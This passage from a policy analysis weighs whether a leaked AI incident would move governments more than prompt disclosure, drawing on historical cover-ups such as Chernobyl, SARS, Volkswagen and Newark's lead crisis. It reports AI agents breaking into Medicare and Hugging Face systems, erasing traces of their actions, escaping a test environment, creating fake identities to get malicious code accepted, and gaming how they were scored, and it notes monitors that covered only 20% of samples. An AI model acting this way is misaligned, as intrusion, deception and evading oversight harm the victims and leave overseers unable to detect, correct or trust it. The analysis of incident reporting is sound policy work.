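Anthropic's delays came mostly from slow detection. OpenAI's delay over the Medicare portal came partly from slow detection and partly from slow reporting. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, calls the breach the latest incident that the company did not know about for months. The weeks between mid-August and 10 September are harder to excuse. But OpenAI then told the government without being asked, described the weakness and offered evidence, so it is unlikely that the company was trying to hide the breach.

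Still, the outside evidence cannot rule out that OpenAI concealed the breach before the email. The messages Australia released come from its own government and do not show what OpenAI's managers said to each other in August. OpenAI may have used a public inbox out of carelessness, or because its security staff followed their usual procedure for reporting a software flaw. According to Bot Mutiny, Marles said that Altman had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier in September. That looks bad, but it doesn't show that Altman knew about the breach at the time.

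Of the four cases, Google's silence comes closest to concealment. The public learned of the incident because a newspaper found out, and Fischer and Presta stress that the company confirmed it only when asked. But Google had told the affected companies, and there is no evidence that it made a false statement. It chose not to publicise an embarrassing fact that no law clearly required it to disclose. By contrast, Cruise's staff repeated to the press a statement that senior colleagues knew was false.

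Investigations also take time for good reasons. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face had to correct parts of its account in the two weeks after its first announcement, including how long the attack had lasted and which outside groups were involved. He thinks the first notice was right to claim no more than the company knew at the time. This shows that a company can disclose early and correct the details later. If it waits for a complete account, it avoids publishing mistakes, but the people affected can't protect themselves in the meantime.

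### Duties to report AI incidents

American federal law contains no general duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI model. Merken and Scarcella list narrower rules that may apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, which might include hiding known security weaknesses. None of these rules clearly covers an AI agent that gets into someone else's statistics portal and takes no personal data.

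State laws on advanced AI are more specific:

- **California.** Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **New York.** From the beginning of 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time.

These laws define critical incidents so narrowly that, according to Fischer and Presta, no known AI break-in has clearly qualified. If the Medicare breach had qualified, a 29-day wait would have missed both deadlines. But both states' laws concern reports to state authorities, so a company could meet the deadline without informing a foreign government.

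The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The legal definition refers to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission says cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. The AI Office may therefore be investigating the quality of a report that the law did not require.

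### Why these incidents are hard to compare

The incidents were not independent. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching its old records in response to the Hugging Face incident. Without the prompt disclosure in July, Australia might have heard about the breach even later, or never. By October, officials had been reading about rogue agents for months. OpenAI had just apologised to Australia and begun publishing regular reports of unexpected behaviour by its models, so the same delay that drew little comment in July could now look like a broken promise.

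The political reactions were also out of proportion to the harm. The Hugging Face intrusion was technically by far the most serious incident, and OpenAI disclosed it fastest. The visa forms and the police tip did almost no damage, yet the White House responded with a demand to the whole industry. Someone comparing only these two cases might conclude that delay affects the reaction more than harm does.

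A simpler explanation is that officials reacted more strongly when the victims were governments. The late disclosures that angered officials all involved government systems, while Google's late disclosure involved private companies and drew much less official attention. Albanese and the White House were speaking partly as victims, and they had the power to act on their grievance. Separating the effect of delay from the effect of who the victim was would require a case in which a developer got into a government's systems and told that government within a day, and none of these incidents fits that description.

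## What the cases share and where they differ

Nine of the cases so far involved a cover-up, and their political results differed widely. The table omits the AI incidents of 2026 because nobody has shown that any of them was a cover-up. It counts the European Union's vehicle testing law as a domestic rule.

| Case | Who hid the facts, and for how long | Who exposed them | Was harm continuing? | Was a reform already drafted? | Could existing law punish? | What followed |
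|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Soviet government: the accident for under 3 days, much of the contamination for almost 3 years | Swedish scientists, later the Soviet press | Yes | Guidelines, but no treaty | Plant managers, but not the state | Attention, punishment for the accident, two conventions |
| SARS | Officials in Guangdong and Beijing, up to 5 months | A retired surgeon, through *Time* | Yes | Yes | Officials, but not the state | All four kinds of response |
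| TEPCO | The company, up to about 15 years | A former General Electric inspector | No injuries | Partly | Partly | Attention, resignations and shutdowns, new inspection rules |
| Volkswagen | The company, about 7 years | Independent road tests, then US regulators | Yes | Yes, in Europe | Yes, but Europe rarely did | Attention, heavy US penalties, a European law |
| Tobacco | The companies, about 40 years | A paralegal, then state lawsuits | Yes | Treaty proposed but not drafted | Yes, through the courts | Attention, large payments, a treaty |
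| Asbestos | Manufacturers, about 40 years | Sick workers' lawyers | Yes | Workplace limits, but no ban | Yes, through damages | Attention, compensation, a US ban 47 years later |
| PFAS | DuPont, about 20 years | A farmer's lawyer | Yes | No | Yes, mainly through damages | Slow attention, compensation, water limits 23 years later |
| GM | The company, about 20 months after identifying the defect | A bereaved family's lawyer and expert | Yes | No | Yes, as fraud | Attention, a $900 million forfeiture, modest new rules |
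| Cruise | The company, about 10 days from California's DMV | Another public agency | Cars with the same fault kept driving | Rules already in force | Yes | Attention, a lost permit, few new rules |

The length of a cover-up does not reliably predict the response. The Soviet Union stayed silent about Chernobyl for less than three days, and two treaties followed within five months. Asbestos manufacturers hid evidence for four decades and faced mainly lawsuits. New international agreements followed in only three cases. In all three, the danger crossed borders or came from a product sold worldwide, and an international organisation could organise the drafting.

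Continuing harm can't explain the differences, because every case except TEPCO involved continuing harm or at least a continuing risk. TEPCO's leaders resigned and Japan changed its law even though the hidden cracks had hurt nobody.

### Reforms that were already prepared

Exposure often helps a reform that somebody has already prepared. WHO, the European Commission and Japan's engineers had started work on new rules or standards years before the SARS, Volkswagen and TEPCO cover-ups came to light.

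Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee describe two more examples in their book *Billionaire Backlash*, which Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) reviews. In early June 2013, the European Union's data protection bill seemed close to failure, with more than 3,000 amendments, most of them from outside the EU. Days later, newspapers published Edward Snowden's first leaks about American surveillance. The following March, the European Parliament passed the bill with only 10 votes against. In April 2010, Republican senators were blocking a bill to regulate banks when a Senate hearing publicised emails in which Goldman Sachs staff had disparaged products the bank sold to its clients. The opposition collapsed almost overnight, and the bill became law within three months. Culpepper and Lee say nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill's substance, but opposing it had become politically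 damaging.

A finished draft helps because anger can fade before officials have written one. Culpepper tells Grossmann (2026), in the interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that he also expects companies to weaken the new rules over time. In 2018, for example, Congress exempted more banks from parts of the 2010 law. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed five years later.

The convention on notifying nuclear accidents is the clearest exception, because nobody had drafted it before Chernobyl. Prepared reforms can also fail even after a cover-up is exposed. The US Senate blocked a national tobacco bill a month after the Minnesota settlement, and a court struck down most of the asbestos ban 14 years after lawyers obtained the industry's letters.

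Exposure can add measures to a response as well as speed it up. The Commission added its own tests and fines to a plan that had included neither, and the final tobacco treaty listed protection from the industry among governments' general duties, which the early texts had not.

Drafts may also exist so often because a danger serious enough for a company to hide has probably already worried some official or campaigner.

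### The *Exxon Valdez*

A disaster can lead to strong reform without a cover-up. On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and the public knew at once. According to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, Representative Walter Jones had introduced the bill that became the Oil Pollution Act eight days before the spill. The Senate approved the final version 99 to 0 and the House approved it 360 to 0, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in August 1990.

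Donaldson (1992), in *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, counts about 15 years of congressional debate and failed proposals before the act. An 1851 law let shipowners limit their liability to the ship's value after the accident, plus its freight. A newer law capped most ships' liability for federal cleanup costs at $150 per gross ton, unless the government could show wilful negligence or misconduct. In 1980, Congress considered stricter oil spill rules but dropped them to save a hazardous waste bill.

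The *Exxon Valdez* spill brought sudden attention to a prepared reform, roughly as SARS did for the health regulations, although nobody had hidden the spill. Such reforms seem to benefit from sudden attention however the public learns of the harm, so their success after cover-ups is not evidence that concealment helped.

One advantage of openness was that legislators could see that oil spills kept happening, which a cover-up would have hidden. In June 1989 three more spills occurred within two days, off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston. A year later the *Mega Borg* released 5.1 million gallons of oil in the Gulf of Mexico.

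The act still took nearly 17 months, although Mulkern (2010) recalls in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* that both parties, the industry and environmental groups had agreed that a law was needed. When she wrote, Congress was struggling to respond to another enormous spill, in the Gulf of Mexico, so a public disaster does not guarantee a quick law either. The *Exxon Valdez* also isn't a pure example of voluntary disclosure, because Exxon could hardly have hidden a grounded tanker.

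### Rules about reporting and rules about the danger

After a cover-up, governments have more often improved reporting and inspection than reduced the danger itself. After Chernobyl, a new convention required countries to notify each other of nuclear accidents, but the Soviet Union's other reactors kept running. After the TEPCO scandal, Japan's inspectors gained power over company records, but reactors could now run with known cracks. Europe introduced tests and fines for carmakers while letting diesel cars exceed the laboratory emissions limit on the road. Congress responded to GM's deceit by raising maximum fines and creating rewards for whistleblowers.

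Exposed cover-ups seem to lead to reporting rules more than safety limits, probably because companies can keep fighting the limits after they have been caught lying. By contrast, the Oil Pollution Act, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, required double hulls on tankers and made polluters pay more. Nobody had lied about the spill, so legislators had less reason to concentrate on reporting.

The tobacco treaty is an exception to the pattern, because most of it deals with the danger of smoking and only a few passages respond to the industry's deceit. Governments had known for decades that smoking was deadly and did not need the industry's files to work out what to do about it. The American asbestos ban and PFAS limits also deal directly with the danger, but they came too long after the cover-ups were exposed for the exposure to have contributed much.

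Better reporting can still prevent harm, and it gave WHO earlier warning of COVID-19 than of SARS. But it can also draw attention away from a greater danger, as Japanese officials' preoccupation with inspection records may have done before the Fukushima tsunami.

### One company or a whole system

Governments seem more willing to change the rules when a cover-up discredits a whole system of self-reporting. SARS showed that WHO could not rely on governments' own figures, and TEPCO's records showed that Japanese power companies' own inspections were unreliable too. In Europe, the Volkswagen scandal cast doubt on a system in which carmakers paid the firms that tested their cars. In the United States, the scandal looked more like one company breaking a sound law, and the rules hardly changed. Cruise and GM also looked like individual offenders, though lawmakers criticised GM's regulator too.

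Several cases don't fit the pattern. In 2006 and 2007, Japanese power companies admitted to more hidden incidents, but the government saw less need for reform than in 2002. The dispute over COVID-19 raised the same doubts about governments' reports as SARS had, but the changes that followed were weaker. In both cases, an earlier reform had already closed the most obvious gap. That doesn't explain American tobacco, where the files discredited a whole industry but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over it until 2009.

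Existing law could instead explain why the responses differed. American regulators already had strong powers against Volkswagen and Cruise, so they needed fewer new ones. The cases that seemed to involve one bad company are mostly the ones where the law was already adequate, and nine cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

The distinction is also partly circular, because a scandal may look systemic in hindsight because reform followed. Politicians also argue over whether a scandal is about one company or a whole system. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent donor to the Democrats. Prospect cites a survey taken soon afterwards in which 31% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans blamed insufficient regulation. The two parties never agreed on what had gone wrong, and the scandal did not produce the reform that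 Culpepper and Lee think it could have.

Evidence of a long deception may achieve even less when people have already made up their minds. In 2015, reporters revealed that Exxon's scientists had modelled global warming since the late 1970s, although the company later spent decades casting doubt on climate science. Culpepper and Lee find that the revelation had no visible effect on American climate policy. They argue that voters had settled views on climate change by 2015, whereas they had few firm opinions about banking rules in 2010.

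### Flint and Newark

The water crises in Flint, Michigan, and Newark, New Jersey, look at first like a cover-up and an honest failure. In 2014, officials switched Flint to a cheaper water source, and lead from old pipes leached into the tap water. They insisted the water was safe until outside scientists and a local paediatrician showed that it was not. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease killed at least a dozen people. In January 2016 President Obama declared a federal emergency, and prosecutors eventually charged 15 people, including the former governor, but won no convictions on serious charges. Newark also had lead in its water, but the political response was much smaller, and its crisis is easy to describe as a simple problem of corroding pipes.

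But Newark's officials also misled residents. The New York Times' *Behind Tainted Water in Newark, a Cascade of Dubious Decisions* reports that the first official warning came in July 2017, when the state told the city that lead levels were too high. After a second warning, Mayor Ras Baraka sent every resident a brochure saying the water met all federal and state standards. Fuller information about the lead tests appeared in one paragraph on the fifth page. In February 2018 a consultant told senior water officials that the chemical that had kept lead out of the water for two decades appeared to be failing.

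The city kept saying that the problem affected only a few homes. In October it said it had just learned that the problem was widespread, and it began giving away 40,000 filters. The consultant's email became public that December through a lawsuit, according to *Newark Said Its Water Was Safe, But It Was Warned Of Problems* (Yi, 2018). *In Echo of Flint, Mich., Water Crisis Now Hits Newark* (Leyden, 2018) describes nearly a year and a half of official denial.

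When the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued Newark in June 2018, the city's water director replied that the water was "pure, safe" and met all regulations. *Statement by Andrea Adebowale, Newark Director of Water and Sewer Utilities* also gave an average of 27 parts per billion of lead in samples from homes with lead pipes, well above the federal action level of 15. Her distinction between the water in the city's mains and the lead that privately owned pipes added to it was accurate about the source of the lead, but didn't help the people drinking the water.

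Newark published its test results, so it did not hide the lead itself. Baraka said he had only wanted to give people the facts and had not known whether the problem was widespread. But after February 2018, senior officials had reason to doubt the city's reassurances and did not correct them, which looks like a cover-up of how widespread the problem might be.

Concealment alone therefore can't explain why Flint provoked the stronger response. In Flint, officials had caused the contamination by trying to save money, people had died, and the story broke at the start of a presidential election year. Newark's voters re-elected Baraka by a large majority in 2018, months before the consultant's warning became public.

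The greater punishment in Flint did not bring faster repairs. Newark replaced its lead pipes between 2019 and 2021, while Flint did not finish until July 2025. NRDC's *Fighting for Safe Drinking Water in Newark* notes that the plaintiffs in Newark sought only safe water, not money. Newark may also have acted faster because the Flint crisis had shown the harm lead pipes could do. But the earlier scandal did not make Newark's officials more honest. One critic told E&E News, in *As new lead crisis brews, did we learn from Flint?*, that she was surprised to hear them use the same talking points as Flint's officials.

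### What the famous cases leave out

Every case in the table became public, but many cover-ups never do. The closest thing to an estimate of how many comes from research on corporate fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, based on older frauds that came to light when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed and its former clients faced extra scrutiny. If the same share held for hidden disasters, the response to an exposed cover-up would have to be three times as strong as the response to prompt disclosure for concealment and prompt disclosure to provoke equal responses on average. A third is only a rough guide, because securities fraud is a different offence and a hidden epidemic may be harder to keep secret than false accounts.

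Larger samples don't fully solve the problem. In *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, Hail, Tahoun and Wang studied more than 2,000 scandal episodes in 26 countries over more than 200 years. They found that scandals tend to precede regulation, but also that regulation tends to precede more scandals. The first finding supports the idea that governments regulate in response to scandals, but the sample contains only scandals that became known, and the researchers didn't compare them with similar harms that companies reported themselves.

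Choosing famous cases also exaggerates how often disasters lead to reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries instead of picking well-known disasters. Countries that had suffered more frequent or more severe floods, storms and other natural hazards did not later improve their disaster policies more than others. The governments scored their own progress, and planning for floods differs from regulating companies, but the result suggests that the *Exxon Valdez* is an unusually successful example of reform after an open disaster, and SARS may be one after a hidden disaster.

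Only seven of the 14 prominent crises in *Conclusions* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2008) led to policy reform, even though most were public from the start. The other seven brought minor adjustments or nothing. The researchers warn that their selection of crises does not support general conclusions, and the same is true of the selection of the nine cover-ups.

Severity is the hardest thing to separate from concealment, because people have more reason to hide serious harm. Between 2010 and 2015, American public companies lost an average of about 3.6% of their share value in the month when outsiders discovered a cyberattack the companies had hidden, compared with 0.7% when they disclosed an attack themselves. The hidden attacks were also somewhat worse, averaging 4.9 on a ten-point severity scale, compared with 4.3 for the disclosed ones. Investors may have been punishing the concealment as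 well as the damage, but it is unclear how much of the loss came from each, because a difference in severity scores can't be converted directly into a difference in share price.

The TEPCO case comes closest to avoiding this problem, because the company reported some cracks and hid others, and nobody resigned over the ones it reported. But by the time all its reactors were idle, TEPCO had also admitted falsifying leak tests, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding cracks.

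## Whether a leaked AI incident would move governments more than a disclosed one

If an AI developer hid a serious incident and somebody leaked it, governments would probably punish the developer more harshly than if it had reported the incident at once. They might also adopt stricter reporting rules. But many hidden incidents would never leak, so hiding them would probably weaken governments' response on average. These are forecasts, because nobody has yet shown that a developer of advanced AI models covered up an incident like those of 2026.

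### How much stronger the response would have to be

As with other cover-ups, hiding an AI incident strengthens the political response on average only if *p* × *E* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the chance of exposure, *E* is the response after exposure and *D* is the response to prompt disclosure. If *p* is 0.3, for example, *E* must be more than about 3.3 times *D*.

This leaves out the harm that an early warning might have prevented by letting other developers fix the same fault. If that harm is worth 5 units, concealment has to make up 15 units instead of 10, and *E* must exceed 50. The developer may also have deleted its logs by the time of the leak. If the missing evidence weakens the response by a fifth, *E*, which assumes complete evidence, would have to exceed 62 units, over six times *D*. The figures are invented, but they show how quickly the threshold rises.

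Evidence can also disappear without a human cover-up. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to erase traces of what they had done. In *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026), he says the law should make developers preserve such records.

If a developer hides five incidents, each with an independent 30% chance of exposure, there is an 83% chance that at least one comes out. Suppose this exposure reveals the other four. If five prompt disclosures would together have provoked five times the response to one, *E* must be six times *D* for concealment to produce the same expected response. But if people got used to the reports and reacted only to the first, 1.2 times *D* would be enough. Concealment is therefore more likely to produce the stronger response if the public stops paying attention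 to disclosed incidents.

The answer also depends on whether the government response is measured by punishment or by new rules. A developer that promptly reports a minor incident may face no penalty, so almost any penalty for hiding it would be a stronger response. But much of that penalty would be for the lie, and it would do little to make AI safer beyond deterring others from lying. It is harder to show that a leak would do more to bring about new rules, because disclosed incidents have already led governments to consider them.

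### What the chance of exposure depends on

*p* could be low even if the developer hid the incident clumsily. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the steps required for an incident to appear in a public database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, create a record that survives and report it, and the database must pick up the report. For a hidden incident, outsiders or a leaker would have to complete the first four steps. If each had an independent 74% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 30% of the time.

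A concealed incident is more likely to be exposed when an agent enters somebody else's systems, because it leaves traces the developer doesn't control. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes how the independent laboratory Transluce used public records to find that AI agents were probing data providers for weaknesses as early as March 2026. Before that discovery, the earliest known activity of this kind was in May.

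If a model sabotages a test inside the company, all the records may be on the company's own servers. The company then decides what to record, how to label it and when to publish it. It may also have missed the incident. In two of the cases OpenAI reported, its monitors covered only 20% of samples from the training or test runs involved. Exposing an internal incident would probably take an employee with access to the files. Some insiders are willing to speak out. A researcher did so on resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, but that warning was about the pace of development, not a hidden incident.

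Officials would learn a lot from internal incidents about whether developers can control their most advanced models, which developers often use internally before release. But outsiders may be least likely to discover these incidents.

### The response to incidents that companies disclosed

Researchers often use the term "warning shot" for an event that does limited harm but reveals a much larger danger. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, examines why the Hugging Face attack got so much attention when earlier incidents had not. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic reported deep inside a 244-page document that its Claude Mythos Preview model had escaped a test environment. Neither incident drew much political reaction in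 the United States.

After OpenAI announced its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data. The essay suggests that the incident reached politicians partly because the companies themselves stressed its importance, whereas little-known security firms had provided the details of the Mexican case. The responses may also have differed because the Mexican victims were foreign and a human attacker was to blame, while OpenAI's models had chosen their target without instructions. Still, a company could dispute a leaked account for months, but it would struggle to dispute an incident it had announced itself.

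OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three break-ins by its models. Carson reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Hugging Face attack when he called on the industry to slow down, and that Altman publicly agreed. Both promised independent evaluators lasting access to their companies. These promises are voluntary, but they suggest that *D* is already fairly large for a striking incident, which makes it less likely that *E* is 3.3 times as large.

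### What a leak might add

A leak would discredit self-reporting, on which most current rules depend. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from developers, hacked companies, independent researchers and government testers, although several jurisdictions already required reports. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient, and proof that a company had lied would make that argument much easier to win.

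Legislators would also have a reform ready to adopt, as they did after several of the historical cover-ups. Kara recommends that developers report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. He also wants independent investigations of the serious ones, rules on which data developers must keep, and checks that developers have fixed the faults.

An AI company's files might also be more useful to regulators than the asbestos industry's letters were, because leaked agent logs and internal safety assessments could show both what managers hid and what the model did. The files would identify the people responsible, which makes a scandal easier to follow.

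*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions under which an incident might lead governments to restrict AI development. It should come early enough to act on, make a strong impression, and be sudden and unexpected. People must also see AI as the cause and turn against further development, and a suitable policy must be available. The interviewer in IST's *Q&A* expects a loss of control over AI to come gradually at first and then suddenly. A leak during the gradual stage could help meet the suddenness condition by revealing years of small failures in one day, but it would come later than prompt disclosure and might leave less time to act. *Warning shots* favours a halt to more capable AI and concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response.

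There are several reasons to expect less from a leak:

- Rivals could say that one company had behaved badly and that the rest of the industry was sound. Cruise and General Motors became isolated cases in much this way.
- Experts might disagree about what had happened. Lemieux and Abouzeid find that the 2026 incidents often fit several explanations, such as a badly configured test, unclear instructions or a model exploiting flaws in how its developer scored it. An accused company would choose the least alarming one, and outsiders might lack the logs to refute it.
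- The company would probably have replaced the model by then. Developers release new leading models every few months, so it could call the failure a problem with an old system. Legislators would have to take its word for this unless somebody independent had tested the new one.
- People may simply be used to AI incidents. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls this "frog boiling," and thinks cyberattacks are especially vulnerable to it. Governments may also respond to an AI cyberattack by buying more AI to defend themselves.

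A leak would probably produce somewhat more attention than disclosure, much more punishment and a modestly better chance of new rules. An effect on new rules 3.3 times as large seems unlikely. It would be most plausible if legislators had been ignoring disclosed incidents and the leaked files proved that several companies had been lying.

### When a government hides the incident

Governments can cause AI incidents too. In late July 2026, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Some agents created fake identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute published a report on 4 August, a week after the tests ended. The report included the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which companies' reports often leave out.

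If a company had hidden those actions, its government could have searched its offices, questioned its staff and fined it. A government that hides an incident is much harder to investigate. Foreign governments can't order it to open its files, and its own courts may accept that the files are military secrets. If the harm crossed a border, other governments would have a grievance, as they did after Chernobyl and SARS. They would also have a strong argument for verification, since an agreement that relied on each country's own declarations would look naive.

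But the same exposure could make other governments less willing to sign an agreement with the government that had lied. It might also be hard to agree on the facts. Anyone with a detector could measure the fallout from Chernobyl, whereas a leaked computer log might be a forgery, particularly if it came from a rival's intelligence service. The accused government could deny everything, and its allies might prefer to believe it.

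A mathematical model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives another reason for pessimism. In the model, rivals race to build AI that matches human abilities, and a disaster would hurt both the leader and the follower. A warning shot may convince them that the disaster would be worse than they had thought, but this makes leading and following less attractive by the same amount, so it doesn't change their choice between the two. If each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the warning shot even speeds up the race. It slows the race only if it leads to new liability rules or other measures that change what the rivals stand to gain or lose.

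The model does not include cover-ups, but exposing one could plausibly make this problem worse. A government that learned its rival had hidden a loss of control would trust the rival's systems less, and might decide that it had to develop advanced AI first. The model also leaves out much of what influences real governments, such as voters and allies. Even so, exposing a state's cover-up seems more likely to produce demands for verification than an agreement that includes verification. An agreement would be more likely if both sides had suffered similar incidents and could check each other without relying on trust.

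### What an agreement might contain

Britain has already proposed an international agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
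2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The British government wants this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The agreement is still a proposal, and no exposed cover-up prompted it. Burnham's main concern was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

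If a cover-up came out during the negotiations, a duty to report incidents would be the easiest part to strengthen. After the historical cover-ups, governments improved reporting more often than anything else. Governments would have to decide which incidents must be reported, a question that divided the negotiators of the nuclear notification convention. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. It draws partly on international aviation rules, which call for investigating near misses without assigning blame.

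Inspection would be harder. The compact's third aim could become a right for outside experts to examine a developer's logs and unreleased models. Governments might accept this for companies but refuse it for their own military laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites it as a case where fear of exposing secrets led to under-reporting. AI developers have valuable secrets too, so they would probably demand strict limits on what inspectors could see and publish.

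Limits on development are the least likely result, and none of the compact's four aims includes them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which governments agree to such limits. After an AI system causes a major problem and governments manage to delete every copy of it, they restrict the size of new training runs and verify each other's compliance. The danger itself persuades them to do this. A leaked cover-up would probably have the same effect only if the files showed that the developer had been unable to control its model.

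Limits on frontier AI would also give governments and companies new reasons to manipulate the record of incidents. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a period without incidents would be weak evidence for relaxing the limits, and warns that someone who wanted to keep them could stage an incident. By the same logic, anyone who wanted to relax the limits would have a reason to hide real incidents. An agreement would therefore also need reliable reporting and inspection.

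*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis." It allows for exceptions, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which it calls an example of swift action. A crisis does not have to involve a cover-up.

### Making disclosure cheaper than concealment

A company deciding whether to report an incident faces the same calculation with its own costs. If disclosure would cost it $10 million and the chance of exposure is 30%, hiding the incident is cheaper on average unless exposure would cost more than $33 million. A low chance of exposure therefore makes concealment both worse for reform and more tempting to a company that wants to avoid reform.

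Governments can raise the chance of exposure, increase the penalty for hiding an incident or make honest reporting less risky. Kara suggests testing "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. Independent Australia similarly argues that organisations will hide near misses if disclosure brings only punishment. European aviation law imposes a duty to report, protects the people who do so and requires identifying details to be removed from reports. Such protection would have to be narrow, however. Victims should still be able to claim compensation, and a company should not escape liability for recklessness just by reporting an incident promptly.

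*Warning shots*, an essay that argues against relying on a disaster to make governments act on AI, calls some people's hope for one "grim." It points out that less harmful incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, and public statements about the risks can also change opinion. The same objection applies to hiding an incident in the hope that a later leak will cause more outrage. Even if *E* were more than 3.3 times *D*, hiding the incident would expose people to a danger they knew nothing about for the sake of a political result that might never come. Anyone who has evidence of an incident and wants stricter rules can publish it now and explain why it matters.
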